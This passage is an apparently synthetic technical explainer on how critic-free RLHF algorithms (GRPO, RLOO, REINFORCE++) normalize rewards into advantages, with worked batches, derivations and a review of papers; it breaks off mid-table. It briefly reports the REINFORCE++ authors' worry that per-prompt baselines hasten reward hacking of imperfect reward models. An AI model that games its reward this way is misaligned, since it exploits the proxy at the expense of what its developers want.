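# Normalizing advantages across the batch or within each prompt in REINFORCE-style RLHF

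## How critic-free training turns rewards into advantages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Before RLHF, the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. During RLHF, it writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimization algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes runs that repeat this loop for thousands or millions of batches. Developers now also use the loop on math and programming problems, where a program checks the answer.

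The algorithms differ mainly in how they turn rewards into advantages. An advantage is a number that determines whether training raises or lowers an answer's probability, and how strongly. A reward of 0.8 is high if the model usually gets 0.3 on that prompt but low if it usually gets 0.95, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward. Many algorithms then divide by a standard deviation to keep advantages on a similar scale. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm from DeepSeek, uses the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. REINFORCE++, an alternative from 2025, takes the standard deviation from the whole training batch, and in one version the mean as well. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

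A response is one complete answer sampled from the model. A group is the set of G responses to one prompt in one training step, and the batch is the set of all N responses to all prompts in that step.

### Where the rewards come from

In classic RLHF, the scores come from a learned reward model, which is a second network trained on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to output a real number r for each response so that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) mention this equivalence in another context in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. It bears directly on the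 choice of baseline, because differences in learned scores are more meaningful between responses to the same prompt than between responses to different prompts.

Verifiable rewards are simpler because a rule gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. These rewards mean the same thing on every prompt, but the model earns a 1 much more often on some prompts than on others.

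### The REINFORCE gradient and its baseline

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) · r(x, y). Training needs the gradient of this quantity, meaning the direction in which to move the weights so that it rises fastest. Nobody can list all possible responses, but the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses that the model itself would produce:

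∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992. The gradient ∇log π(y | x) gives the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely, and the reward scales the step in that direction. The estimate is computed by sampling responses, multiplying each response's gradient by its reward, and averaging the results. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that make up the text), so a single reward for the whole response multiplies the gradient for every token in it.

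The estimator is correct on average but noisy in any one sample. With rewards of 0 and 1, it pushes up the probability of each correct response and makes no update from wrong ones. With rewards of 10 and 11, it pushes up every response strongly, and the useful signal is the small difference between these large pushes. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces this noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* why the subtraction doesn't change the estimator's average. The extra term is b times the average of ∇log π, and that average equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

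A toy case makes the gain in variance visible. Suppose a model has one adjustable weight and two possible responses, one right and one wrong, each with probability one half. The direction ∇log π is then +0.5 for the right response and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a sample contributes 0.5 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a right response contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a wrong one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average has not moved and the noise has gone entirely. (The average reward is not always the ideal baseline. In this toy model the ideal is one minus the success rate, which equals the average only at one half. But the average reward is easy to estimate.)

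The argument requires only that the baseline not depend on the response it is used to evaluate. An average over a group that includes the response slightly violates this condition. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) points out that leaving the response's own reward out of the average fixes this.

### Why the critic went

For years the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a critic, another network trained alongside the model to predict from each partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates. It limits these updates by clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further away once it has moved more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its value when the model wrote the token. RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting point.

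The critic takes a lot of memory and is hard to train well. Lambert, in *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, counts four networks in memory during PPO: the model, the critic, the frozen copy and the reward model. At seven billion parameters, each takes about 14 gigabytes, so the weights alone take about 56 gigabytes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the reward model usually scores only the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token.

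Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that language models mostly do not need a critic. PPO was developed on tasks where a network starts from random weights and high-variance gradients can ruin training. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so the variance is less harmful. They tested this by varying the PPO setting that trades variance against bias. Reward fell steadily as they relied more on the critic's intermediate predictions, and the setting that ignored those predictions did best. That setting still used a learned baseline, so the result is stronger evidence against using the critic's predictions for unfinished responses than against having a critic at all. But they also compared whole algorithms on summarization and dialogue data, and REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage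 points in win rate. Clipping also made little difference, affecting the loss less than 5% of the time in their runs.

Without a critic, the baseline has to come from the rewards themselves. The option that takes the least compute is a running average of all rewards so far. Ahmadian and colleagues found that averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt worked much better, but it requires more sampling, which takes time. Verifiable rewards also remove the need for a reward model, and Liu and colleagues drop the KL penalty and its frozen copy of the policy as well, leaving one of the original four networks.

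### Five recipes

Let r be the reward of one response. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards in its group, and M and S the mean and standard deviation of all N rewards in the batch. The difference r − m is the centred reward, and S′ is the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. In this notation the recipes are:

| Recipe | Mean comes from | Standard deviation comes from | Advantage |
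|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | the other G − 1 responses in the group | no division | r − (G·m − r)/(G − 1) |
| GRPO | the group | the group | (r − m)/s |
| Mean-only | the group | no division | r − m |
| REINFORCE++ | the batch | the batch | (r − M)/S |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | the group | the batch | (r − m)/S′ |

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF from earlier work by Kool and colleagues. Its formula simplifies to G/(G − 1) × (r − m), which is the mean-only advantage multiplied by a constant. With eight responses per prompt, that constant is 8/7, and as Liu and colleagues remark, the learning rate can absorb it. Including a response in its own baseline therefore does little harm, since it shrinks the expected gradient by one eighth without changing its direction.

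Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu and colleagues proposed, uses the mean-only advantage. It also removes GRPO's division of each response's loss by the response's length, so comparing the two algorithms as published does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

The REINFORCE++ formulas come from *REINFORCE++* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue that scaling by a single group's standard deviation is biased and unstable. Their plain version works with one response per prompt, so a batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 different prompts, compared with 256 when each prompt gets four responses. Subtracting the group mean would not work with one response per prompt, because the mean of a single reward is the reward itself and every advantage would be zero. In the baseline version, they also subtract the batch mean of the centred rewards before dividing, but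 this changes nothing because centred rewards sum to zero within every group.

Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation is older than any of these algorithms. Liu and colleagues describe it as a common trick in reinforcement learning, and Lambert's PPO code includes it as "whitening", to stop batches with unusually high or low rewards from producing outsized gradients. GRPO changed this practice by dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt instead.

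The recipes thus combine two decisions, which the survey by Wang and colleagues lists separately in its outline of the training loop. One is the source of the baseline, and the other is whether to divide by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither. The mean determines the sign of an advantage, and so whether a response counts as a success or a failure. The divisor is positive, so it cannot change the sign. If it comes from the batch, it scales every advantage in that step by the same factor, much as a different learning rate would. If it comes from the group, the factor differs from prompt to prompt, and some prompts gain influence over others.

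With a learned reward model, the choice of mean also matters because the comparisons used to train the model may not fix the overall level of its scores for each prompt. Scores for one prompt might be around 5 and those for another around −2 for this reason alone. Subtracting the group mean removes this offset, but subtracting the batch mean leaves it in, so training pushes up even the worst response to the first prompt. *DeepSeekMath* makes a related point, that group statistics suit reward models because the models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

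Both statistics can also be computed over groups other than one prompt's responses or the whole batch. Wang and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, a system in which one model both invents and solves programming tasks. It samples one response per prompt and normalizes within six pools, each made up of the responses in the batch that share a task type and a role.

GRPO and REINFORCE++-baseline add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, so their advantages depend only on rewards. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, so it affects M and S and makes the advantage vary from token to token. Comparing plain REINFORCE++ with GRPO as published therefore changes the mean, the divisor and where the penalty is applied all at once, and often the number of responses per prompt too.

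### One batch, worked through

This example uses four prompts with eight responses each, rewards of 0 or 1, and no KL penalty. The model gets 7 of 8 right on prompt A, 4 on prompt B, 1 on prompt C and all 8 on prompt D.

For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the fraction correct. That gives 0.331 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.331 for C and 0 for D. Over the whole batch, 20 of 32 responses are correct, so M is 0.625 and S is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.484. The centred rewards vary less because centring has removed the differences between prompts. Their variance is the average of the four group variances, 0.117, so S′ is 0.342.

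| Prompt | Response | RLOO | GRPO | Mean-only | REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7 of 8) | correct | +0.143 | +0.38 | +0.125 | +0.77 | +0.37 |
| A | wrong | −1.00 | −2.65 | −0.875 | −1.29 | −2.56 |
| B (4 of 8) | correct | +0.571 | +1.00 | +0.5 | +0.77 | +1.46 |
| B | wrong | −0.571 | −1.00 | −0.5 | −1.29 | −1.46 |
| C (1 of 8) | correct | +1.00 | +2.65 | +0.875 | +0.77 | +2.56 |
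| C | wrong | −0.143 | −0.38 | −0.125 | −1.29 | −0.37 |
| D (8 of 8) | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.77 | 0 |

Plain REINFORCE++ gives every correct response an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one −1.29, regardless of the prompt. The single success on C, where the model nearly always fails, therefore gets the same advantage as each routine success on D. All the other methods compare a response with other responses to the same prompt, so the advantages for the rare success on C and the rare failure on A are the largest in magnitude in their columns.

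GRPO and REINFORCE++-baseline give the lone failure on prompt A similar advantages, −2.65 and −2.56. On prompt B, a failure gets −1 under GRPO and −1.46 under REINFORCE++-baseline. The important difference is in the ratio between the prompts. Under the mean-only recipe, the advantage of the failure on A is 1.75 times as large in magnitude as that of a failure on B (0.875 against 0.5). REINFORCE++-baseline keeps that ratio because it divides both by 0.342. GRPO raises it to 2.65 because it divides the failure on A by 0.331 and the failure on B by 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the same seven-to-one split to illustrate how GRPO inflates advantages on prompts where the model almost always gets the same result.

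Prompt D shows the effect of the choice of mean most clearly. Under group centring, eight equal rewards make every advantage zero. GRPO's formula then gives 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor, and Lambert lists the resulting errors among the common silent bugs. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards such groups. REINFORCE++ instead gives each of the eight responses +0.77. If the model solves D every time, their contributions to the gradient cancel on average, for the same reason that a baseline is harmless, and add only noise to the step. If its true success rate is 95%, it will still get eight out of eight about two times in three. Reinforcing the correct responses then takes some probability away from failures that didn't appear in this sample, so the contributions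 carry a little information.

D also affects the other prompts, even under REINFORCE++-baseline, where its own advantages are zero. Its eight zeros lower S′. Without D, S′ would be 0.395 and the lone failure on A would get an advantage of −2.21 instead of −2.56. Real batches hold hundreds or thousands of responses, so no single prompt moves the divisor this much, but the share of solved and hopeless prompts in a batch does move it this much.

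Two implementation details change the numbers in the table. The table's standard deviations use a divisor of G, as in Lambert's formula, but PyTorch, which his code uses, divides by G − 1 by default. With that divisor, GRPO's −2.65 becomes −2.47. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 also doubles every entry in the RLOO and mean-only columns, but it doesn't change the columns that divide by a standard deviation.

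## What REINFORCE++ proposed and how the proposal changed

REINFORCE++ is essentially PPO without the critic. It keeps PPO's clipped update and the KL penalty, but subtracts the mean of the whole batch instead of a critic's prediction. Hu and colleagues released the first version in early 2025 and the ninth that November. Between those versions, their main criticism of GRPO shifted from its baseline to its divisor.

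### One training step

The eighth version of REINFORCE++, from mid-2025, describes an algorithm in which the model writes one response to each prompt in the batch. The formulas also work with more than one response per prompt, and the paper's own math runs used eight per question.

A reward model or a rule then scores each complete response, and the algorithm charges the response for drifting from the starting model. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the token's probability under the model that wrote it divided by its probability under the frozen starting model. A token pays for its own log-ratio and for those of the tokens after it, but not for earlier ones, which it could not have influenced:

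return at token t = r(x, y) − β · (sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end)

The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drift. The math runs used β = 0.001. At that value, a correct 1,000-token response with a reward of 1 and an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token has a return of 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.9 at the first token, 0.95 halfway through, and almost exactly 1 at the last token.

The algorithm then normalizes across the batch by subtracting the mean of all the token returns and dividing by their standard deviation. Because these statistics are computed over tokens, longer responses affect them more. Suppose a batch holds one correct response of 100 tokens and one wrong response of 300, with no KL penalty. Half the responses are correct, but the mean over tokens is 0.25, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong one −0.58. With equal lengths, they would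 get +1 and −1.

REINFORCE++ uses PPO's update. For each token, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, with the usual 20% clipping. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response, which is the same division by length that Dr. GRPO removes from GRPO.

PPO's advantage formula has one setting that discounts later rewards and another that controls how much to rely on the critic's intermediate predictions. With both at 1, the advantage is all the reward still to come minus the critic's prediction, and removing that prediction leaves exactly the return above. Unlike the critic's prediction, the batch mean doesn't depend on the prompt or the text so far. Hu and colleagues accept that this reduces precision when rewards are sparse or delayed.

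### The variant with a group baseline

In REINFORCE++-baseline, subtracting the batch mean after the group mean changes nothing if all responses are the same length. If wrong responses are longer than correct ones, the token-weighted mean is slightly negative. Subtracting it then gives a small positive advantage even to prompts whose responses all scored the same.

REINFORCE++-baseline and GRPO use different formulas for the KL penalty in the loss. Let x be a token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. GRPO penalizes x − 1 − log x, known as k3, and REINFORCE++-baseline penalizes ½(log x)², known as k2. Both are zero when the two probabilities are equal and nearly the same when the probabilities are close, but they differ more as the probabilities move apart. The k2 term pushes the token's log-probability with strength log x, and k3 pushes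 it with strength x − 1. These strengths are 2.3 and 9 for a token that the starting model found ten times as likely, and −2.3 and −0.9 for one it found a tenth as likely. Hu and colleagues prefer k2 because its gradient matches the one from putting the log-ratio in the reward, and they regard k3 as a biased approximation. Comparing GRPO with REINFORCE++-baseline as published therefore changes both the KL term and the divisor, unless the experimenter turns the penalty off.

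Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss also changes its weight. Plain REINFORCE++ divides both the reward and the penalty by the batch standard deviation, but the baseline variant divides only the reward, so the penalty's weight relative to the raw reward is β · S′. In the earlier four-prompt batch, S′ was 0.342, so this weight would be about a third of β. It would be even smaller if the rewards within each group were more alike. The same happens in GRPO, but separately for each prompt.

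In the eighth version, Hu and colleagues recommend the baseline variant for hard problems and for tasks in which the model calls tools over several turns. Many prompts in such tasks produce only failures, and subtracting the group mean gives those failures an advantage of zero. They left plain REINFORCE++ out of their tool-use experiment because they had found this filtering "crucial for stable training". They recommend the plain version where it is hard to get several rewards for the same starting point, for example when a reward model scores each step of a solution.

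REINFORCE++ also recommends rewards of −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1 for the plain version. Without a KL penalty, this choice makes no difference to standardized advantages, but with the penalty inside the reward, doubling the gap between right and wrong halves the penalty's relative weight. Any observed benefit probably came from that change in weight or from another step, such as the reward clipping that is also applied.

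### From one version to the next

In the early 2025 text, Hu and colleagues claim that RLHF doesn't need a separate baseline for each prompt at all, and that such baselines speed up overfitting and reward hacking. The eighth version still gives their full reasoning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is trained and tested in the same environment, and the reward is by definition what the designers want. A language model trains on one set of prompts and then has to answer others, and its reward only approximates quality. An accurate baseline for each training prompt helps the model find the highest-scoring response to that prompt, but Hu and colleagues worry that the model may be learning the quirks of the prompt set or the reward model. They also argue that sampling several responses to one prompt makes the batch less varied, so training overfits particular tokens.

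The point about variety is plausible, but the point about baselines is harder to accept. Replacing an accurate baseline with a crude one adds noise without changing what the model is learning to maximize. Noise can sometimes protect against overfitting, but showing that it does so here would need separate evidence, and a lower learning rate might have the same effect.

In the early text, the group-mean variant appears in an appendix. There Hu and colleagues object only to dividing by the group's standard deviation, not to subtracting the group mean. They say the division worsens overfitting to easier prompts.

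The eighth version moves the variant into the main account of the method, on the grounds that several responses per prompt help on reasoning tasks. It also includes a proof that GRPO's advantage is biased, and says that with a large batch, REINFORCE++ can treat the batch mean and variance as constants "without introducing bias into the policy gradient estimation". The older argument against prompt-specific baselines remains in the list of contributions, which calls them "ineffective", but an appendix calls subtracting the group mean crucial for tool use. The limitations section says that the method offers no fundamental theoretical advance and does not clearly beat GRPO when the test problems resemble the training problems.

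The November 2025 version uses the phrase "effectively unbiased" instead. The qualifier is needed because the supporting argument relies on the divisor approaching a constant as the number of rewards grows, and a real batch is finite. This version also recommends the group-mean variant for reasoning and tool use, which largely abandons the original claim that a baseline for each prompt does harm.

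### The charges against per-prompt scaling

In the November version Hu and colleagues bring three charges against what they call "local normalization".

REINFORCE++ argues mathematically that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased. A response's own reward affects the standard deviation it is divided by, so the divisor varies with the response. According to the paper's theorem, for any finite group, the expected value of GRPO's advantage, given a response's true advantage, does not equal that true advantage.

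The charge of instability concerns prompts whose responses all get nearly the same reward. The standard deviation is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. The resulting advantages are still bounded, because none of G numbers can lie more than √(G − 1) standard deviations from their mean. With eight responses, no GRPO advantage can exceed 2.65 in magnitude, however small the spread. For a batch of 1,024 rewards, the limit is about 32. The real problem is that GRPO can treat trivial differences the same as large ones. If a learned reward model gives four responses a score of 1.00 and the other four 1.01, GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would for scores of 0 and 5.

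The third charge is that per-prompt scaling makes the model overfit to particular training prompts, especially simple ones, at the expense of prompts it has not seen. This is an empirical claim that can't be tested through the mathematics of the divisor alone.

Hu and colleagues class RLOO with GRPO as local normalization, although RLOO doesn't divide the advantage by anything. The objection that local normalization is unstable therefore can't apply to RLOO. Neither can the proof of bias, since RLOO has no divisor and leaves each response out of its own baseline. The remaining objection is overfitting, which in RLOO would have to come from the group baseline or from sampling several responses per prompt. REINFORCE++-baseline has both. When responses are of equal length, its advantage is RLOO's multiplied by one number for the whole batch, so it is hard to see how RLOO could overfit for either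 reason and REINFORCE++-baseline not.

### Where batch normalization came from

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) lists batch normalization of advantages among the usual additions to PPO, following two papers from 2017, one of them the original PPO paper. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that rewards differ greatly in scale between environments, and that normalizing advantages is meant to let the same learning rate work in more of them.

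Hu and colleagues also write that batch normalization helps avoid instability from excessively large advantages, and they cite a large Google study. In that study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks, such as hopping and walking, while varying over 50 design choices. One choice was whether to normalize advantages within each minibatch, the small portion of a batch used for a single update. They found that this "seems not to affect the performance too much", whereas normalizing the network's inputs was crucial on four of the five tasks. Their default configuration leaves advantage normalization off. The study therefore supports the claim only weakly, though it gives no evidence of harm either.

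*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, cites the same study, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, for a different point, that normalizing within a group of answers gives extra weight to easy and hard questions. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who do make that point, but Andrychowicz and colleagues tested only minibatch normalization, on agents that had no groups of answers.

Other results from the same period are mixed. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), advantage normalization improved PPO on some simulated control tasks and made it worse on others. The paper's explanation is that dividing by the standard deviation in effect changes the step size during training. On some tasks the standard deviation of the advantages fell quickly and then levelled off, which lengthened the steps, while on others it rose gradually, which shortened them.

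*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that normalizing advantages harmed the training of agents learning to navigate to a target. One suspected cause was that advantages are small early in training, so dividing by their small standard deviation produces spikes in the gradient. GRPO is said to be unstable for the same reason, but in this paper the statistics came from minibatches. A second form of normalization avoided the early damage but still made training unstable later, so small divisors were not the only problem.

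Larger batches should help with some of this. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), statistics from small minibatches are noisy, which is one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' default setup, a minibatch held 64 of 2,048 time steps. REINFORCE++ takes its statistics from the whole batch, which is an improvement on using minibatches.

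A bigger difference is that PPO subtracts the critic's prediction for each state before normalizing advantages, so the batch mean makes only a small correction. In plain REINFORCE++, the batch mean is the only baseline. Experience with PPO is a better guide to REINFORCE++-baseline, which subtracts the group mean before normalizing across the batch.

Even there, batch normalization has a known weakness late in training. As a model approaches its best performance, its advantages should shrink, and its updates should shrink with them. *Muesli* (2021), which describes a related algorithm, notes that normalized advantages stay large even then, and relies on a falling learning rate to compensate. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports the same problem in PPO training. Removing batch normalization left the training reward about the same but improved validation results on the AIME 2025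 math competition. Normalization had been enlarging the small advantages that remained once the model had nearly fitted the training set. This is some evidence against the idea that batch normalization protects against overfitting, although the comparison was with no normalization, not with per-prompt scaling. By the same reasoning, the mean-only advantage should be safer late in training than either kind of scaling, because it shrinks as the responses to each prompt become uniformly correct.

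## Which prompts each kind of scaling emphasizes

Hu and colleagues claim that per-prompt scaling makes a model overfit to simple prompts. Part of this claim can be checked with arithmetic. With rewards of 0 and 1, per-prompt scaling does give extra influence to prompts that the model nearly always solves, but it gives exactly as much to prompts that the model nearly always fails. The effect is also much smaller at common group sizes than the usual formula implies.

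### From advantages to an objective

Take a group in which k of the G responses are correct. Let g₊ be the average of ∇log π over the correct responses and g₋ the average over the wrong ones. The mean-only advantage is 1 − k/G for a correct response and −k/G for a wrong one. Multiplying each response's gradient by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

mean-only update = (k/G)(1 − k/G) · (g₊ − g₋) = s² · (g₊ − g₋)

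because the variance s² of 0/1 rewards is exactly (k/G)(1 − k/G). Per-prompt scaling divides this by s:

GRPO update = s · (g₊ − g₋)

Bay and Yearick (July 2026) call the second formula the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference g₊ − g₋ points away from the wrong responses and toward the correct ones, and s sets the length of the step. The formula holds for any group that contains both kinds of response. It also appears in the earlier *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), so Bay and Yearick's main addition is working out what it implies for small groups.

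In a very large group, k/G approaches the success rate p, and g₊ approaches ∇p/p. This is because the model produces each correct response with probability π, a share π/p of all correct responses, and π · ∇log π = ∇π. Summing ∇π over the correct responses gives ∇p. The probability of a wrong response is 1 − p, so by the same reasoning g₋ approaches −∇p/(1 − p). The difference g₊ − g₋ is then ∇p/(p(1 − p)), and the two updates become

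mean-only: ∇p

per-prompt: ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Mean-only training therefore raises the average success rate, while per-prompt scaling raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reached the same result in the same month as Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Batch scaling divides every prompt's ∇p by the same number, so it also raises the average success rate. This holds for both versions of REINFORCE++ if the batch is large enough to treat its mean and standard deviation as constants. The derivation covers the first update on a fresh batch, before clipping has any effect, and leaves out the KL penalty and the division by response length.

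Both p and 2 arcsin √p are highest at p = 1. Davis and Recht point out that the choice between them makes no difference with a single prompt, or at the optimum of a model flexible enough to solve every prompt. The choice can still affect which prompts improve first, and which ones end up with lower success rates when the same weights can't solve them all. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformed success rate to p itself, and they expect the best choice to vary with the task.

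### What "overweights" means

Per-prompt scaling weights a small gain in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Gaining one percentage point on a prompt with a 95% success rate therefore counts as much as gaining 2.3 points on a prompt with a 50% success rate. Liu and colleagues named this the "question-level difficulty bias".

Success rates near 0 and 1 are harder to change, so prompts with those rates don't necessarily move the model more when they get a larger weight. A small change in the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), changes the success rate p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient with respect to the logit is therefore proportional to p(1 − p) under mean-only or batch scaling, and equal to √(p(1 − p)) under per-prompt scaling.

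| Success rate | Weight on a gain in p, per-prompt scaling | Logit gradient relative to a 50% prompt, mean-only or batch scaling | Logit gradient relative to a 50% prompt, per-prompt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 25% or 75% | 2.3 | 75% | 87% |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 36% | 60% |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 | 19% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 4% | 20% |

A prompt the model gets right 95% of the time has less influence than one it gets right 50% of the time, with or without per-prompt scaling. Its influence is 44% of the 50% prompt's with per-prompt scaling and 19% under the mean-reward objective, so per-prompt scaling overweights it only relative to that objective. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would roughly maximize the log-odds. Every prompt would then have the same logit gradient, so per-prompt scaling is halfway between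 that rule and mean-only training.

*What Broke & Why* describes the bias of per-prompt scaling as larger advantages on very easy and very hard prompts, but only the rarer outcome on those prompts gets a larger advantage. In the earlier seven-to-one group, the average magnitude is 0.66, compared with 1 on an evenly split prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the squared advantages average 1 on every prompt, so by that measure per-prompt scaling weights all prompts equally.

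### Small groups weaken the bias

The weights above assume very large groups. In a group of eight responses that includes both successes and failures, the standard deviation is at least 0.331, the value for a single success or a single failure. The true standard deviation for a prompt with a 5% success rate is 0.218, so dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies a rare success less than the large-group formula implies.

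Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, derived the exact weight for a finite group. As p approaches 0 or 1, it approaches √(G − 1) instead of growing without limit. Their formula gives these ratios at common group sizes:

| Responses per prompt | Weight at p = 0.05 or 0.95, relative to p = 0.5 | Limit of this ratio as p approaches 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
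| 4 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 16 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| Very large | 2.29 | none |

With two or three responses per prompt and 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation causes no difficulty bias. Every group that contains both rewards has the same standard deviation, so the division has the same effect as changing the learning rate. With four responses, the bias is at most 7%. It grows with the group size, so sampling more responses to get better statistics also moves the objective further from the average success rate.

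Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. In the limit of many responses per prompt, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total gradient under the mean-only rule and 24.7% under per-prompt scaling. They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts with the same spread of difficulty and eight responses each, and the two shares were closer, at 14.3% and 17.0%.

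### Easy prompts and hard prompts

The weight is the same at p and at 1 − p, so the formula does not favor simple prompts over hard ones. With 0/1 rewards, rewards are most diverse on prompts with p near 50%, and per-prompt scaling gives these prompts the smallest weight. The formula therefore also fits poorly with the mechanism that Hu and colleagues propose in their November 2025 version, that the policy may overfit "on simple prompts where it's easy to generate diverse rewards".

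Easy prompts can still gain the most if the batch contains many of them. Suppose 80% of the prompts have a success rate of 95% and the other 20% have a success rate of 50%. On the logit scale, the easy prompts supply 43% of the gradient under mean-only or batch scaling. Under per-prompt scaling, they supply 50% with eight responses each and 64% with very large groups. If the 80% were hard prompts with a success rate of 5% instead, their shares would be the same.

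An easy dataset produces this situation from the start, and a long run can produce it later as the model learns to solve its prompts. Okonkwo and colleagues report that groups with all-equal rewards make up about half of a uniformly sampled batch and become more common as the model improves. These groups contribute nothing under group centring, but an increase in all-correct groups usually means that more prompts are also close to a 100% success rate. The trend is not always visible in a small run. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with 256 responses per step. The number of responses in mixed groups fell from 184 at the first step to 144 at the last in one run, but rose from 112 to 168 in another with a different random seed.

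In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under the mean-only rule. Some of that gap may come from step size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles the advantages, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never above 0.5. When a group has a single success, dropping the division shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128, according to calculations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each simulated prompt also had its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt could not help or hurt another, as it can in a language model, where prompts share weights.

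Removing the division takes away the extra weight on easy prompts, but it also takes away the extra weight on hard ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a more selective change, which multiplies GRPO's update by the group's failure rate. With large groups, the weight on a prompt with success rate p becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at a success rate of 5%, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. They note that the developers of the reasoning model Kimi 1.5 achieved much the same effect by sampling prompts in proportion to their failure rate.

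### Whether advantages "explode"

Near-equal rewards cannot end up "causing the advantage to explode", contrary to what Hu and colleagues write, because of the limit of √(G − 1) given earlier. To prove the limit, let c be the centred reward with the largest magnitude. Centred rewards sum to zero, so the other G − 1 must sum to −c. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it c²/(G − 1). Adding c² shows that the sum of all G squares is at least c² · G/(G − 1). Dividing by G gives s² ≥ c²/(G − 1), so |c/s| ≤ √(G − 1).

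A group of eight reaches its limit of 2.65 when one reward differs from seven equal ones, and identical rewards give advantages of zero. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation of a mixed group can't even get close to zero. Learned reward models are different, because their scores can lie arbitrarily close together. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to each of two prompts, and these eight responses make up the whole batch:

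| Prompt | Scores | Per-prompt scaling | Batch scaling of the centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.310, 2.312, 2.313, 2.317 | −1.18, −0.39, 0, +1.57 | −0.002, −0.001, 0, +0.002 |
| Second | −0.7, 1.3, 2.3, 6.3 | −1.18, −0.39, 0, +1.57 | −1.66, −0.55, 0, +2.22 |

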